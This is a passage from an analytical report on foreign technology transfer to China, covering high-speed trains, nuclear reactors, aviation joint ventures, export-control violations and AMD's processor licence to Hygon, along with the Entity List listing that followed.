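Kawasaki objected when China applied for international patents on high-speed trains. Its chairman, Tadaharu Ohashi, said the company would take legal action if the patents violated its contracts. *Did China steal Japan's high-speed train?* (Fitzpatrick 2013) quotes Harada Takuma, who had worked on the project for Kawasaki: "We had a legal agreement; we felt safe." Harada said the licence limited the technology to use within China.

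The ministry replied that the CRH380A was a different train. Xinhua's *China's high-speed rail better than Shinkansen* (2011) reports that it had 9,600 kilowatts of power, compared with the CRH2's 4,800, and a speed of 380 km/h, compared with 200–250. The ministry also said that the derailment coefficient, the ratio of sideways to vertical force between wheel and rail, had fallen from 0.73 to 0.13. Its spokesman, Wang Yongping, said that China's design for the bogie, the frame that carries the wheels, differed from other countries' designs and was patented in China.

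Experts cited in Knowledge at Wharton's *China's Awkward Quest for Bullet Train Technology* thought the CRH380A used the same technology as the CRH2. An engineer at a Siemens subsidiary told Caixin that the CRH380 was really a Siemens train with a reshaped nose. Siemens had licensed its designs to CNR, so he presumably meant the CRH380B, which CNR developed.

Both sides can be partly right, because a train can be much faster than its predecessor and still contain a licensor's technology. Lin and colleagues note that patent law barred Chinese firms from patenting the technology they had received but allowed them to patent their own improvements to it. The ministry's performance figures are good evidence that CSR improved the train, but they have no bearing on Kawasaki's complaint that its licence ruled out exports.

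The patents were also an odd target for Kawasaki. *Rail Patents 'Do Not Violate IPR'*, a news report republished by China's patent office, CNIPA, counts 21 international applications. Most came from CNR and a railway research academy rather than from CSR, Kawasaki's former partner, according to China Daily's *Safeguarding train technologies* (2011). CSR was still considering whether to apply for US patents on the CRH380A. Kawasaki later dropped its plan to sue, so no court decided what the licence allowed.

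### How much Chinese research contributed

On 26 February 2008, the railways and science ministries agreed to develop trains that could run at 350 km/h or faster, secure Chinese rights to them and export them. The science ministry invested nearly 10 billion yuan, and the programme included 25 universities, 11 research institutes and 51 laboratories and engineering centres.

Railway officials put the fees for transferring foreign technology at 2.3 billion yuan, while Jin Luzhong, a former science official, told Caixin that the ministry had paid $500 million, or about 4 billion yuan, by the end of 2006. Even by the higher figure, China spent at least twice as much on its own research. But spending doesn't measure what each contributed, because a blueprint can save years of work that would cost far more than the licence.

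To measure how the transfers affected Chinese patenting, Lin and colleagues compared patent applications before and after 2004, in cities with and without a CSR or CNR subsidiary, and in the transferred technologies and all others. They estimate that the transfers raised applications in the relevant technologies by 42% in the receiving cities. The increase was still about 20% when they left out patents from CSR, CNR and the ministry's certified suppliers, so other firms seem to have benefited too.

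These other firms benefited almost only in cities where universities had patented in related fields before the transfer. The published version, *Does foreign technology transfer spur domestic innovation?* (Lin, Qin and Xie, 2021), also finds higher productivity and revenue in nearby firms. Knowledge spread mainly to firms with similar technology, and supply links mattered less. Foreign designs were therefore most useful where Chinese engineers already knew enough to use them.

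However, the study's estimate of the transfers' effect probably includes some of the results of domestic research. The state's research programme began in 2008, within the study's "after" period, and funded work on the same technologies. Excluding rail suppliers removes some of the effect of the construction boom, but not the effect of research grants to universities and other firms.

Domestic research explains the later trains better than the first ones. Zhang Shuguang, a railways ministry official, said that without foreign technology, China might have needed more than ten years to catch up. The new trains then had to meet Chinese requirements. *Indigenous and Integrated Innovation Driving the Boom in China's High-Speed Rail Technologies*, an account by participants in the programme, describes national targets that included an experimental speed of 420 km/h.

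Some important parts remained foreign. In 2004 the government let Knorr-Bremse, a German maker of train brakes, build a wholly owned factory in Suzhou without transferring its technology. By 2012 the company had supplied 80% of the brake components on China's fast trains. The Chinese Academy of Engineering (2021) still described braking systems as imported. It quoted a railway expert who said that China could develop its own, but that cost and responsibility for safety were concerns. Knorr-Bremse's success suggests that a supplier could refuse to share its technology if the ministry had no substitute it trusted.

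### The AP1000 contract and the CAP1400

China chose Westinghouse's AP1000 reactor in December 2006. Its leaders planned to raise nuclear capacity from 7,500 megawatts to 40,000 by 2020, according to World Nuclear News' *Westinghouse chosen by China*, so the first four reactors could lead to many more orders. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, authorised the export of equipment for four reactors and named the sites.

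In May 2007 the Chinese government founded the State Nuclear Power Technology Corporation (SNPTC) to absorb the AP1000 technology and develop Chinese designs from it. Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese 3rd Generation Nuclear Technology Development* quotes SNPTC's chairman, Wang Binghua, as saying that the company would make the industry more self-reliant. The sale therefore included training a company that was meant to end its reliance on Westinghouse.

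The partners signed the contracts on 24 July 2007. "They can't take our design and promote it; there are restrictions," Dan Lipman, a senior vice president at Westinghouse, said in World Nuclear News' *Westinghouse words on tech transfer* (2007). By November 2010, Westinghouse had handed over more than 75,000 documents as the first part of the technology transfer, according to a press report reposted in Time.Graphics' *US group gives China details of nuclear technology*.

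SNPTC soon took over work that Westinghouse might have hoped to do. Atomic Insights' *Next Round of AP1000s in China Will Actually Be CAP1000s* quotes a trade report that Westinghouse had "no major involvement" in two more AP1000 reactors planned at Xianning in Hubei province. The Electricity Forum's *Westinghouse has no major 'impact' on China Nuclear Plant* reports that when Westinghouse filed for bankruptcy in 2017, SNPTC's successor, the State Power Investment Corporation (SPIC), said this would not substantially affect its reactor projects, including the CAP1000 (the Chinese version of the AP1000) and the larger CAP1400.

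The CAP1400 reactor is the main test of which intellectual property each side owned. Zheng Mingguang, head of the Shanghai institute that designed it, told China Daily (2014) that China held the intellectual property rights to the complete design and could export it. Industry accounts attribute these rights to the transfer agreement, which they say gave Chinese firms ownership of any derivative with an output above 1,350 megawatts. Power Magazine's *China's CAP1400 Clears IAEA Safety Assessment* puts the reactor's gross output at 1,500 megawatts, above that threshold.

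If the accounts are right, Westinghouse agreed in advance that China would own the design of a larger reactor based on the AP1000, so SNPTC had a commercial reason to make the reactor bigger, apart from the extra electricity. The full contract is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether Chinese ownership covers every AP1000 component that the larger design keeps. SPIC claimed 1,052 patents when it announced in 2020 that it had completed the design, but The National Law Review notes that SPIC did not list them.

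### The 2014 indictment

An American grand jury alleged that Westinghouse also lost technology it had not agreed to share. The indictment, filed with the U.S. District Court (2014) in western Pennsylvania, charged five officers of the People's Liberation Army with hacking American companies and a trade union. One of them, Sun Kailiang, allegedly broke into Westinghouse's computers on 6 May 2010 and took designs for the AP1000's pipes, pipe supports and pipe routing. According to the indictment, the designs would let a competitor build a similar plant without paying to design those parts.

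Westinghouse was then building the four reactors. It was still negotiating over technology transfer with its Chinese partner, a state-owned company that the indictment does not name, and was also discussing further reactors. In December 2010 and January 2011, Sun allegedly stole emails from senior managers, including the chief executive, about their strategy for those talks and the chance that the partner would become a competitor. Between 2010 and 2012, the hackers allegedly took at least 1.4 gigabytes of emails and attachments from Westinghouse, roughly 700,000 pages.

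A buyer that knew a seller's strategy would have an advantage in negotiations even if it never used the designs. But the indictment's account of these intrusions does not say that the partner ordered them or received the files. The Chinese government called the charges "ungrounded and absurd", according to R&D World. The accused were believed to be in China, and the evidence has not been tested at trial.

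According to the indictment, Westinghouse's contracts barred the Chinese company from using its materials and components in competing plants outside China or for military purposes. The company also needed Westinghouse's approval to pass the technology to firms that the contracts did not list. Terms like these can bind a partner, but they give no protection against someone who takes the files without permission. Even if every allegation is true, it would be wrong to attribute the CAP1400 mainly to theft, because Westinghouse had already handed over tens of thousands of documents under the licence.

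### The French line and the Taishan plant

Chinese firms developed another reactor, the Hualong One, partly from French technology. Framatome of France supplied two reactors for the Daya Bay plant near Hong Kong, which began commercial operation in 1994. China General Nuclear (CGN), a state-owned company, developed a Chinese version of their design, the CPR-1000, and built many of these reactors. The French side kept intellectual property rights that restricted exports of the CPR-1000.

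CGN and its state-owned competitor, China National Nuclear Corporation (CNNC), then each developed a more advanced design, and the government had them combine the two as the Hualong One. The new reactor has additional safety systems and a core of 177 fuel assemblies, compared with 157 in the French reactors at Daya Bay. These changes took substantial Chinese engineering, but they also helped free the design from the French restrictions. The first Hualong One entered commercial operation at Fuqing, in Fujian province, in January 2021, and CNNC has built two in Pakistan.

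France's state-owned electricity company, EDF, instead became a shareholder in a joint venture at Taishan, in Guangdong, that owns two EPRs, large reactors of French design. EDF holds 30%, CGN 51% and a Guangdong provincial energy company 19%. The reactors were the first EPRs to operate, so EDF gained operating experience as well as a share of the profits.

EDF could not shut down the first reactor on its own when some fuel rods were leaking in 2021, despite its stake, its board seats and its expertise in the French design. It asked for a special board meeting to obtain more data. In July it said that it would have shut the reactor down under its French procedures, but that the decision belonged to the joint venture. CGN announced a shutdown about a week later.

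### What the sellers earned and lost

The sellers earned more from China than the first contracts suggest. DW's *Full Speed Ahead* (2009) reports that Siemens won a €750 million share of an order for 100 trains in 2009, although Chinese factories would assemble them. Bombardier's joint venture later won an order for 80 trains worth about $4 billion. Bombardier put its share at about $2 billion, more than five times its share of the first 40 trains. Kawasaki's partnership ended in 2008.

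Alstom's account of its own record is less consistent. In 2011 its chief executive, Patrick Kron, said the company had been more careful than Siemens or Kawasaki about giving up key technology. But in a 2006 announcement, Alstom had described its Chinese order as its second experience of technology transfer, after South Korea.

The sellers lost business abroad slowly. Caixin reported in 2012 that Chinese companies had not yet exported a single competitive high-speed passenger train. In 2015, however, Indonesia chose a Chinese bid over a Japanese one for its Jakarta–Bandung line. Fitzpatrick reports that Chinese companies undercut Japanese offers by about half. Lower costs and state loans contributed to that advantage, so the licensed technology cannot account for all the orders Japan lost.

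The Chinese market itself may have been a larger loss. CSR and CNR merged in 2015 to form CRRC. ITIF (2021), an American think tank that wants governments to restrict Chinese rail companies, puts CRRC's share of the global market at 70%. It estimates that foreign makers of high-speed trains would have obtained twice as many US patents if that share had been 15%. But most of the world's high-speed lines are in China, so CRRC would have a large global share even if it exported very little. Foreign firms also might not have won the Chinese orders if they had refused to share technology in 2004, because the ministry could have returned to the China Star.

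In nuclear power, the licence led to many more reactors but not to comparable business for the seller. Westinghouse (2024) counted 16 reactors based on the AP1000 in operation or approved in China. Only the first four came from its original contract. Westinghouse does not say how much it earns from the other 12, though it may still sell parts and services for them.

Westinghouse has enforced its rights more aggressively in South Korea. In October 2022 it sued two Korean companies to stop them exporting a reactor that it said contained its licensed technology. An American court dismissed the case in 2023, but World Nuclear News' *Westinghouse reaches agreement on IP with Korean companies* reports that the companies later settled. The Korean firms wanted to sell reactors to countries where Westinghouse was also bidding, and a legal dispute could have put those customers off. A Chinese company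 selling to a country that does not buy American reactors would have less reason to settle.

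## Aviation ventures with AVIC and the risk of military use

Westinghouse's contracts barred its Chinese partner from using reactor technology for military purposes. Foreign aircraft suppliers depend on similar promises, and their partner is often the Aviation Industry Corporation of China (AVIC), a state-owned group that makes military and civil aircraft. AVIC and the American manufacturer GE each own half of Aviage Systems, which supplies electronics for the C919, an airliner built by COMAC, a separate state-owned company.

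No public evidence shows that anyone has passed Aviage's technology to the Chinese military. But technology was diverted in two other aviation deals, neither of them a joint venture. In the 1990s, American machine tools went to a factory that makes fighters, and in the 2000s a Canadian company supplied American engine software for an attack helicopter.

### Why civil aircraft technology has military uses

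Avionics are an aircraft's electronic systems. Older aircraft had a separate computer for almost every function, whereas integrated modular avionics (IMA) run many functions on shared computers. GE Aviation describes the C919's IMA as the "central information system and backbone" of the aircraft's electronics. A fighter also needs computers that run many programs without a fault in one disrupting the others. Engineers who have learned to build such a system for an airliner could apply much of that knowledge to a fighter.

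An engine can power a passenger helicopter or an armed one, often with changes only to its control software. Machine tools have even broader uses. A five-axis machine can move and rotate the tool or the metal in five ways to cut complex parts that are light and strong. GAO's *Export Controls* (1996), an investigation by the US Congress's audit office, notes that such machines make military wing structures, landing gear and moulds for consumer products. American defence officials worried that China might use them to build quieter submarines, according to *Chapter 10* of a report by a select committee of the US House of Representatives.

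Safeguards that work for machine tools may fail for avionics. Inspectors can check where a machine tool is, but software can be copied while the original stays in place, and engineers take their knowledge with them when they change jobs.

### What GE contributed

GE and AVIC announced their plan in November 2009. *Ready for Takeoff*, a 2011 RAND study by Cliff, Ohlandt and Yang, reports that COMAC had made clear it expected foreign bidders for the C919 to form joint ventures, especially in fields where Chinese technology lagged. The partners signed their agreement in January 2011, and *Joint venture* (2022), an article by Datenna, a firm that tracks Chinese technology investments, dates the company's formal establishment to 2012.

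GE's main contribution was its commercial IMA technology. The venture also won the orders for the C919's displays, maintenance system, flight recorders and flight management system, but it did not make all of this equipment. GE Aviation said in *Avionics Joint Venture (JV) with Aviation Industry Corporation of China (AVIC)* (2011) that it would supply the recorders and the flight management system itself, and that the venture would buy most of the displays and the maintenance system from its parents and other suppliers.

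GE gained a large order in a field where, according to analysts cited by Cliff and colleagues, it had little experience. In return, it agreed that the venture would be, in GE's words at the signing, the "single route-to-market" for both parents' integrated avionics. A US congressional commission on China noted that GE would transfer ownership of its existing civil avionics business to the venture, according to Defense News (2012). This went further than licensing a design for one aircraft. If GE later fell out with AVIC, it could not simply go back to selling these systems on its own.

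### Keeping military work out

According to GE's 2011 statement, the venture could work only on commercial aircraft and could not support any military application. Independent auditors would check compliance, and a breach would bring "significant remedies". GE spent three years on these protections and briefed the US Departments of Commerce and Defense. A GE spokesman told The Washington Times (2011) that the company also took steps to keep current and former Chinese military officials out of the venture.

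The statement did not name the auditors, promise to publish their findings or explain how the venture would keep its offices and computers separate from AVIC's. The rule on staff also left a gap, because an AVIC engineer who designs fighters need not be a military official. Auditors could check which projects the venture worked on, but would find it much harder to learn what its engineers did after moving to another part of AVIC.

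Equal ownership does not solve this problem, because GE's votes, like Volkswagen's in Shanghai, cover only the venture's own activities. They cannot stop AVIC from using what it learns from the venture in a military project elsewhere. If the board had to approve an investigation into a suspected leak, AVIC's directors could presumably block it. An auditor who can investigate without the board's approval therefore matters more than an extra board seat.

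GE argued that it had a commercial reason to be careful, because it would stop profiting from its technology if someone stole it. That is a good reason to protect trade secrets from competitors but a weaker reason to prevent military use, because a supplier can make money from a customer whose work is partly military.

### Objections in Washington

In the autumn of 2011, two Republican members of Congress from Virginia, Randy Forbes and Frank Wolf, asked the Defense Department to investigate the venture. Forbes claimed that its avionics were based on systems developed for the American F-22 and F-35 stealth fighters. *More calls to investigate GE's China deal* (2011) reports that GE denied any connection. GE also said it had developed the IMA commercially, without direct US government funding.

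Even if GE was right about where the technology came from, AVIC might still have been able to use it in a fighter. GE said only that the IMA had "no immediate application for military aircraft", and a spokeswoman told The Washington Times that it had no "current direct military application". Neither statement rules out a use that would take AVIC several years to develop.

The Pentagon office that reviews technology exports had told Congress that its experts were concerned about Chinese data theft. According to The Washington Times' *GE-China Venture Probed* (2011), the office arranged to meet GE after congressional staff pressed for a review. A congressional aide said the government had let the deal proceed without the formal review Forbes wanted. GE disputed this.

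Forbes and Wolf also wanted the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States to review the venture, according to Inside Defense. That committee examines foreign investment in American businesses, but GE was taking American technology to a new company in China. Datenna cites the venture as an example of gaps in investment screening and export controls.

Other critics objected on economic grounds. AIN's *GE-Avic Deal Highlights Old Suspicions* (2011) cites the Washington Post columnist Steven Pearlstein, who accused GE of selling some of the "crown jewels" of American technology for access to a rigged market. This objection would apply even if AVIC never used the technology in a military aircraft.

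The critics made these predictions before the joint venture had done much work, and no public case has since confirmed that the venture leaked technology to the military. That is some evidence in GE's favour, but a leak of software or know-how could easily stay hidden, and outsiders cannot read the audits.

### The machine tools in Nanchang

In 1992, McDonnell Douglas, an American aircraft maker, agreed to build 40 airliners in China with CATIC, a state-owned company that bought equipment for both the military and civil aircraft makers. CATIC then asked to buy machine tools from an Ohio plant that McDonnell Douglas was closing. The plant had made parts for the B-1 bomber and the Peacekeeper missile. The tools were worth about $5 million and the airliner programme about $1 billion. CATIC wrote in 1993 that the purchase would have "a big influence" on the programme, so McDonnell Douglas had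 a strong reason to help it get the tools.

Nineteen of the tools needed individual export licences. CATIC said it would use them at a machining centre it planned to build in Beijing. The Pentagon's intelligence agency warned that the tools provided more capacity than the 40 airliners required, and the partners were already discussing reducing the number to 20. The day before the Commerce Department approved the licences in September 1994, the US embassy reported that CATIC had still not decided where to build the centre.

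The licences required CATIC to store the tools in one place until the centre was ready and to use them only for McDonnell Douglas's civil aircraft. McDonnell Douglas had to inspect the tools every quarter, and meters were to record their use. Some officials doubted that this would be enough. A meter records how long a machine has run but not what it has made. The company's staff might notice a part that did not belong to the airliner without knowing whether it was for a weapon.

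McDonnell Douglas checked the tools on 24 March 1995 and found that six had gone to the Nanchang Aircraft Company, which made fighters and cruise missiles as well as civil products. One of the six tools, a press for shaping large metal sheets, was partly installed in a building designed for it. American diplomats could not verify this themselves because the Chinese government objected to such inspections.

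The inspection worked, but the response was slow. The Commerce Department took six weeks to suspend the licences for four tools that had not yet left the United States, and six months to open a formal investigation. McDonnell Douglas meanwhile asked for permission to leave the six tools in Nanchang, where they would make parts for training aircraft and motorcycles. The department refused, and the tools moved to the Shanghai factory that was to assemble the airliners. The press arrived there in August 1996, about a year and a half after it had gone to Nanchang. The factory already had two presses and did not plan to use a third.

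GAO concluded that the tools left Nanchang before anyone could misuse them. The case therefore proves that CATIC sent controlled equipment to a military factory, but not that anyone used it to make weapons.

The diversion was also planned before the licence was granted. TAL Industries, a CATIC subsidiary in the United States, certified in April 1994 that the press would go to a warehouse in Beijing. In 2001 TAL did not contest that prosecutors could prove it had knowingly lied, according to the Commerce Department's *People's Republic of China Corporate Entity Waives Soverign Immunity* (2001). TAL paid a $1 million criminal fine and a $1.32 million civil penalty, and lost its American export privileges for ten years.

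McDonnell Douglas paid $2.12 million to settle allegations that its licence applications contained false statements and that the exports broke the licence conditions. The Commerce Department (2001) called this the maximum fine for the alleged violations. Boeing (2001), which by then owned McDonnell Douglas, emphasised that prosecutors had dropped all criminal charges.

### The Z-10's engine software

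In the second case, the foreign supplier knew that its customer was building an attack helicopter. Pratt & Whitney Canada, a subsidiary of the American company United Technologies, supplied ten engines in 2001 and 2002 for the development of the Z-10, China's first modern attack helicopter. The company decided that the engines did not need an American export licence because they were identical to ones it already sold to China for a civil helicopter. But Hamilton Sundstrand, a United Technologies subsidiary based in the United States, supplied the engines' control software and had modified it for a military helicopter. The software therefore needed a licence, and the United States had banned arms exports to China since 1989.

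Pratt & Whitney Canada had known since the project began in 2000 that the helicopter was military. The Chinese side later said it would also develop a civil version. The company's marketing staff privately wondered whether this version was "real or imagined", according to the Justice Department's *United Technologies Subsidiary Pleads Guilty to Criminal Charges* (2012). They also saw a chance for the company to become the only engine supplier for the civil version, in a market it thought could be worth $2 billion.

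Hamilton Sundstrand had believed Pratt & Whitney Canada's assurances that the helicopter was civil, but it stopped work in early 2004 after learning of a possible export problem. Pratt & Whitney Canada then modified the software itself and kept sending it to China until June 2005. The companies told the US government about this only in July 2006, after a group of investors asked whether the work was legal. The companies' disclosure contained false statements.

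Pratt & Whitney Canada pleaded guilty in June 2012. It and the two American companies agreed to pay more than $75 million and to accept an independent monitor for two years. By then, China had put the Z-10 into production. The Justice Department said the companies' help was part of the reason China could develop the Z-10, but did not estimate how long the work would have taken without it.

Nobody had to steal anything in this case, because the supplier accepted a doubtful claim about civil use in order to win later civil orders. GE also had a large civil market to gain from cooperation. This similarity does not suggest that GE broke the law, but it does explain why an independent auditor is a better safeguard than a supplier's own assurance, as long as the auditor can see the customer's programme as well as the supplier's paperwork.

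### Airbus in Tianjin

Airbus shared less of its design knowledge than GE. In 2005 it agreed to open an assembly line for its A320 airliner in Tianjin, its first outside Europe. A final assembly line joins large sections of an aircraft and tests the result, so its workers learn how to build an A320 but not how to design one. Cliff and colleagues found that Airbus and Boeing had transferred technology because of China's leverage over aircraft orders, but that it was mainly older production and assembly technology. Airbus went further in Harbin, where it moved wing-making technology to a separate joint venture.

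Airbus won orders for 432 aircraft from China between 2006 and 2010, while Boeing sold 287. Cliff and colleagues consider local production the key to success in the Chinese market, though they mention other explanations, including Boeing's poor customer relations and, according to Boeing, Airbus's low prices. A joint venture did not guarantee orders. Embraer of Brazil opened one in 2003 that could build 24 regional jets a year, but it had delivered only 36 by August 2010. Chinese airlines expected to have to buy COMAC's regional jet, the ARJ21.

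The Tianjin line has kept growing. ITIF's *COMAC* (2026) reports that Airbus opened a second A320 line in China in October 2025 and delivered its 800th Chinese-assembled A320-family aircraft that December. It also quotes an analyst who sees the C919's resemblance to the A320 as a reason for caution about technology transfer. The resemblance is weak evidence that the design came from Tianjin, because COMAC was designing for the same market and could study A320s that Chinese airlines already owned.

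### What Chinese aviation gained

Cliff and colleagues at RAND had no doubt that foreign cooperation in civil aviation also helped the Chinese military, because many of the skills and technologies have both civil and military uses, but they could not measure how much. They thought a ban by the United States alone would slow China's military progress only slightly and would shift business to European and Asian companies.

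The ventures' effect on civil aircraft was also limited. Foreign suppliers wanted to keep control of their most valuable technology, and most of what they planned to put in the C919 was already flying in other airliners. A later RAND study found 13 American and European companies with joint ventures for the C919. Their managers all worried about theft and thought they had to keep innovating to stay ahead of Chinese competitors, according to AIN's *Study* (2014). RAND's *China Faces Several Obstacles to Building Successful Domestic Commercial Aircraft Industry* (2014) advised China to give up on a national champion and concentrate on small private aircraft.

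China continued with the C919, but ITIF, which wants Western governments to keep their airlines from buying COMAC's aircraft, acknowledges that most of the plane's avionics, engines and hydraulics still come from Western factories. ITIF does not expect a Chinese engine to enter mass production before 2030. In March 2026, Chinese airlines had 219 COMAC aircraft, compared with 2,389 from Airbus and 1,919 from Boeing.

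Suppliers also lost some technology to hacking. The security company CrowdStrike tracked a Chinese group that hacked several C919 suppliers between 2010 and 2015. Recruited insiders put malware on the French engine maker Safran's network at its Suzhou site. In 2018, American prosecutors charged ten people with conspiring to steal secrets from 13 aerospace companies. CrowdStrike believes the hacking saved COMAC several years of development, though that is hard to verify.

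The US government has since listed AVIC as a Chinese military company. The listing does not by itself stop American companies from supplying AVIC, unlike the Entity List, which restricts exports to the parties on it. The listing also did not force GE to give up its half of Aviage. GE Aerospace, as the aviation business is now called, still describes Aviage as a joint venture with AVIC that supplies avionics for COMAC's aircraft.

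In 2025, the US government suspended export licences for the C919 and later restored them. The suspension could delay the aircraft because COMAC still needed imported parts, especially engines. But it could not take back any knowledge AVIC's engineers had already gained at Aviage.

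## AMD's chip venture and the US Entity List

The US government restored the C919's export licences, but it had been stricter with two joint ventures that the American chip designer AMD founded in China in 2016. In June 2019, the Commerce Department added both ventures and their Chinese parent company to the Entity List, which barred anyone from exporting controlled US goods or technology to them without a licence. AMD had already licensed a processor design to the ventures, and it was still earning royalties on their chips in 2024.

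### Two companies for one licence

AMD designs processors, the chips that run a computer's programs. It was short of money when it made the deal. AMD's *10-K* for 2016, its annual report to investors, lists losses of $403 million, $660 million and $497 million for 2014, 2015 and 2016. But AMD could offer a Chinese partner a modern x86 processor, which few other companies could. Most server software uses the x86 instruction set, which Intel developed, so an x86 processor can run it without changes.

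AMD's partner was Tianjin Haiguang Advanced Technology Investment, which now trades on the Shanghai stock exchange as Hygon. A stockbroker's report, *海光信息（688041）* (Fang, 2025), dates the company's founding to 2014. Its majority owner was Sugon, a maker of servers and supercomputers, according to the Commerce Department's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019).

In February 2016 the partners formed two companies with different owners and tasks:

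| | HMC | The design company |
|---|---|---|
| Full name | Chengdu Haiguang Microelectronics Technology | Chengdu Haiguang Integrated Circuit |
| AMD's stake | A majority, usually reported as 51% | A minority, usually reported as 30% |
| Main task | Held the licensed technology | Designed and sold the chips |

AMD contributed patents instead of cash for its shares. It then licensed processor technology to the ventures for about $293 million, which they would pay over several years as the work reached agreed milestones. AMD also provided engineering support and would receive a royalty on sales. Hygon paid for everything else, and AMD had no obligation to put in money.

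The usual explanation for having two companies is a patent agreement between AMD and Intel. Each uses the other's x86 patents, and AMD could reportedly extend those rights only to a company in which it held a majority, as it did in HMC. But chips sold by HMC would have come from a company with an American majority owner, and the Chinese government tends to favour domestic suppliers. The design company could present its processors as Chinese because Hygon owned most of it.

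AMD's majority in HMC did not give it control. AMD told its investors that it could not direct product development, manufacturing or sales on its own in either company, so it did not account for them as subsidiaries. Nokia, by contrast, held a majority of one share in its Shanghai venture and treated it as a subsidiary. AMD's control came from the licence, because it could decide which designs to provide and whether to provide more.

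### What the licence covered

The licence covered Zen, the design behind AMD's first Ryzen and EPYC processors. Hygon's first server chips, Dhyana, looked like near-copies of EPYC, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD Not Conducting Further Technology Transfers of x86 IP to China JV* (2019). The main known changes were to encryption, which had to meet Chinese government requirements.

It is less clear how deeply Hygon's engineers could study Zen. Tom's Hardware first reported that AMD had given the ventures the register transfer level description, roughly a processor's source code. AMD denied this but said the ventures could modify some parts of the design. Sources told Tom's Hardware that other parts of the processor core were off limits. An engineer who can change only selected parts learns less than one who has the full description. China's train makers faced a similar limit when they received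 blueprints without the reasoning behind them.

Intel had shared less than AMD. It worked with Tsinghua University and the chip company Montage on a package that combined an Intel processor with a Chinese encryption chip, but did not give them access to its core technology. Chinese customers could get approved encryption without Intel licensing the processor. The AMD deal, by contrast, gave the Chinese side a processor it could adapt and sell as its own.

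### The quarrel over review

On 27 June 2019, three days after the listing took effect, The Wall Street Journal published an article suggesting that AMD had avoided a security review. Tom's Hardware's *AMD Fires Back at China Chip Accusations in Strongly Worded Statement* summarises the main claim, which was that Pentagon officials had tried to get AMD to submit the deal to the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, and that AMD had refused because it thought the committee had no jurisdiction over joint ventures. Robert Spalding, a retired brigadier general who had worked at the National Security Council, told the newspaper that AMD had shared "the keys to the kingdom".

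AMD's general counsel, Harry Wolin, replied that the company had briefed the Defense Department, the Commerce Department and other agencies starting in 2015, before it formed the ventures. He said that no agency had objected and that the Commerce Department had told AMD the technology was not restricted. The Journal stood by its reporting, according to *AMD Denies Improperly Giving Sensitive Chip Technology to China* (Pressman, 2019).

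Much of both accounts can be true. Like GE with its avionics venture, AMD was taking technology to China, not selling a share of an American business. It could therefore comply with the Commerce Department's export rules and still reasonably argue that the investment committee had no authority over the venture.

The accounts conflict over whether anyone objected. If Pentagon officials pressed for a review, they presumably had concerns, even if their department never sent AMD a formal objection. Officials also have less power in a briefing than in a review, because they can ask questions but cannot necessarily make a company wait or change its plans.

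AMD also argued that the technology performed worse than other processors already on the market. This is a fair point about the military value of a single chip, since China could buy a better one. But the licence may still have been valuable, because buying a chip does not teach a customer how to adapt its design.

### How the Entity List works

A committee from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, joined by the Treasury where appropriate, decides who goes on the Entity List. It needs reasonable cause, based on specific facts, to believe that a party is involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved. The committee can add a party by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one, so a single department can keep a company on the list indefinitely.

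The Entity List restricts those who supply the companies on it. Winston & Strawn's *Five Chinese Entities Involved with Supercomputers Placed on Entity List* (2019), a law firm's note to clients, explains that exporters need a licence to supply these companies with any item subject to US export rules. Such items include American hardware, software and technology, foreign products with a large enough American share, and some foreign products made directly from American technology. Baker McKenzie, another law firm, points out that suppliers outside the United States need a licence too. The Commerce Department set a presumption of denial for Sugon and the ventures, meaning it would normally refuse a licence.

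The committee's main concern was supercomputers. The Commerce Department named Sugon as one of three organisations leading China's work on exascale computers, which can do a billion billion calculations a second. Winston & Strawn link such computers to nuclear weapons development, codebreaking and missile defence. The other two were the National University of Defense Technology and an institute in Wuxi that belonged to the Chinese military. The university had been on the Entity List since 2015, and the department said the university had since used another name and four additional addresses to buy goods.

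Sugon had publicly acknowledged military users of its computers. The department listed HMC and the design company because Sugon owned most of Hygon, which held shares in both, and because it saw a significant risk that they would become involved in military work. It did not accuse either company of any military work of its own. AMD's votes in HMC gave it no say over Sugon's business.

The restrictions did not apply to AMD's other Chinese partners. In April 2016, AMD had sold the Chinese company Tongfu Microelectronics 85% of two plants that package and test chips, one in Suzhou and one in Penang, Malaysia. AMD bought $2.0 billion of services from these ventures in 2025, up from about $265 million in 2016.

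### What the listing stopped

AMD said it had restricted sales to and purchases from the listed companies and taken steps to prevent further technology transfers. Its technical cooperation had in effect ended, but the companies continued to sell chips, even though the press described the ventures as effectively over.

The listing was only one reason Hygon received no newer designs. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, told Tom's Hardware in early June, before the listing, that the licence covered a single generation and that "we are not discussing any additional technology transfers". AMD was about to launch processors based on Zen 2, the next design, and Sugon had planned a supercomputer that used it. Su did not say whether the trade war had influenced her decision. The listing at least prevented AMD from reversing that decision without the US government's permission.

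The ban probably came after AMD had delivered nearly all of what it had promised. AMD recorded income from the ventures of $88 million in 2016, $52 million in 2017, $86 million in 2018 and $60 million in the first three months of 2019. The total of $286 million is about 98% of the agreed licence fee, which depended on milestones. The remaining threat was to withhold future designs, but Su had already said AMD was not offering them.

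The Commerce Department's rule did not require the ventures to return or delete what they had received. It even let shipments already on their way on 24 June continue to China. The rule did cover transfers within China, so a company holding American technology would need a US licence to pass it to Hygon. But the department could hardly monitor what engineers shared inside a group of Chinese companies, when American diplomats had been unable to inspect even the machine tools in Nanchang.

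AMD could also keep receiving money from China, because receiving a royalty is not an export. It recorded $34 million in royalties from the ventures in 2023 and $48 million in 2024, and still held shares in both at the end of 2024. It valued those shares at zero in its accounts, as it had in 2016, so the figure is a poor guide to what a buyer would pay for them. AMD no longer mentions the two ventures in its 2025 note on joint ventures. It reported a licensing gain of $67 million that year, which may include their royalties.

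### Hygon since 2019

Hygon listed on Shanghai's STAR Market, a board for technology companies, in August 2022. Hygon's *2025年年度报告* (2026), its annual report for 2025, puts revenue at 14.4 billion yuan, up from 6.0 billion two years earlier, and profit at 2.5 billion yuan. At the share price Fang gives for 22 December 2025, the company was worth about 500 billion yuan (roughly $70 billion).

Hygon now sells several ranges of x86 processors, from workstation chips to high-end server chips, and has updated them several times. It also makes AI accelerators, which do the large parallel calculations needed to train and run AI models. It offers its own software for them, which it compares to CUDA, the software for programming Nvidia's chips. Hygon counts China's tax authority, customs service, state banks and three main telecoms operators among its accelerator customers.

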